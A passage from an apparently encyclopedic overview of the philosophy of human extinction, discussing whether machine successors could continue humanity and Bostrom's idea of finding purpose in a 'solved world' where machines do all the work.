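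Conscious machines would meet Parfit's concern only if their lives also went well. Scheffler thinks nonhuman successors might provide "some consolation", depending on what they were like and how their history was connected to ours, but he doubts that people would find them as good as human ones. How Frick's argument applies to machines depends on what humanity is. *‘Humanity’* considers the simple definition on which humanity ends when the last *Homo sapiens* dies, but finds that philosophers often seem to mean something more. On the simple definition, no machine could continue humanity. If humanity also consists of its traditions and institutions, machines that kept them up might preserve part of what Frick values.

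### Purpose in a solved world

Some people think extinction would be unfortunate because humanity still has important things to do. *Unfinished Business* develops this idea, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett first proposed, and contrasts it with the view that extinction is bad because of the welfare it would prevent. Capable machines could weaken the idea by doing some of that work themselves, such as curing every disease and answering every scientific question.

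Bostrom examines such a world in *Deep Utopia* (2024). In a *solved world*, technology has overcome practical problems and people govern themselves well. Machines do all the jobs and remove many reasons for effort outside work. People don't need to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into their brains. Even some parenting might be better left to a robot.

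Bostrom thinks life could still be good. People could have intense pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. Other people and tradition would give them some purposes too. For example, if your friend wants a song written by you, a machine cannot write it for you.

The last people might still be able to fill their days with games, which Scheffler also discusses. Buying a hotel in Monopoly matters only inside the game, so news of humanity's end would not make it any more pointless. But Scheffler suspects that people enjoy games partly as a rest from things that really matter, so playing might lose its appeal if nothing outside the game mattered.

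Passing on a language, a craft or a family's stories would be harder for machines to take over than most other work. They could record every song, but a recording wouldn't satisfy someone who wants her grandchildren to sing them. If machines provided everything else, some people might therefore have a stronger reason to have children, because raising the next generation would be one of the few serious tasks left.
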